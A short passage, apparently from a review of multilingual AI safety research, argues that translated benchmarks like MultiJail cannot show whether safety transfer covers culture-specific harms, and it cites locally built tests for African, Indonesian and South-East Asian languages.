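The main test sets behind these methods can't show whether transfer covers harms specific to other cultures, because their prompts were translated from English and include only harms that English speakers thought of. Researchers have since built tests around local cultures, including UbuntuGuard for African languages and IndoSafety for Indonesian ones, both cited by Neuwinger and colleagues, and SEA-SafeguardBench for South-East Asia, listed in Lemofouet and colleagues' review. A model that did well on MultiJail after transfer but badly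 on these tests would have learned to apply English safety in more languages, and would still need local data to handle local harms.
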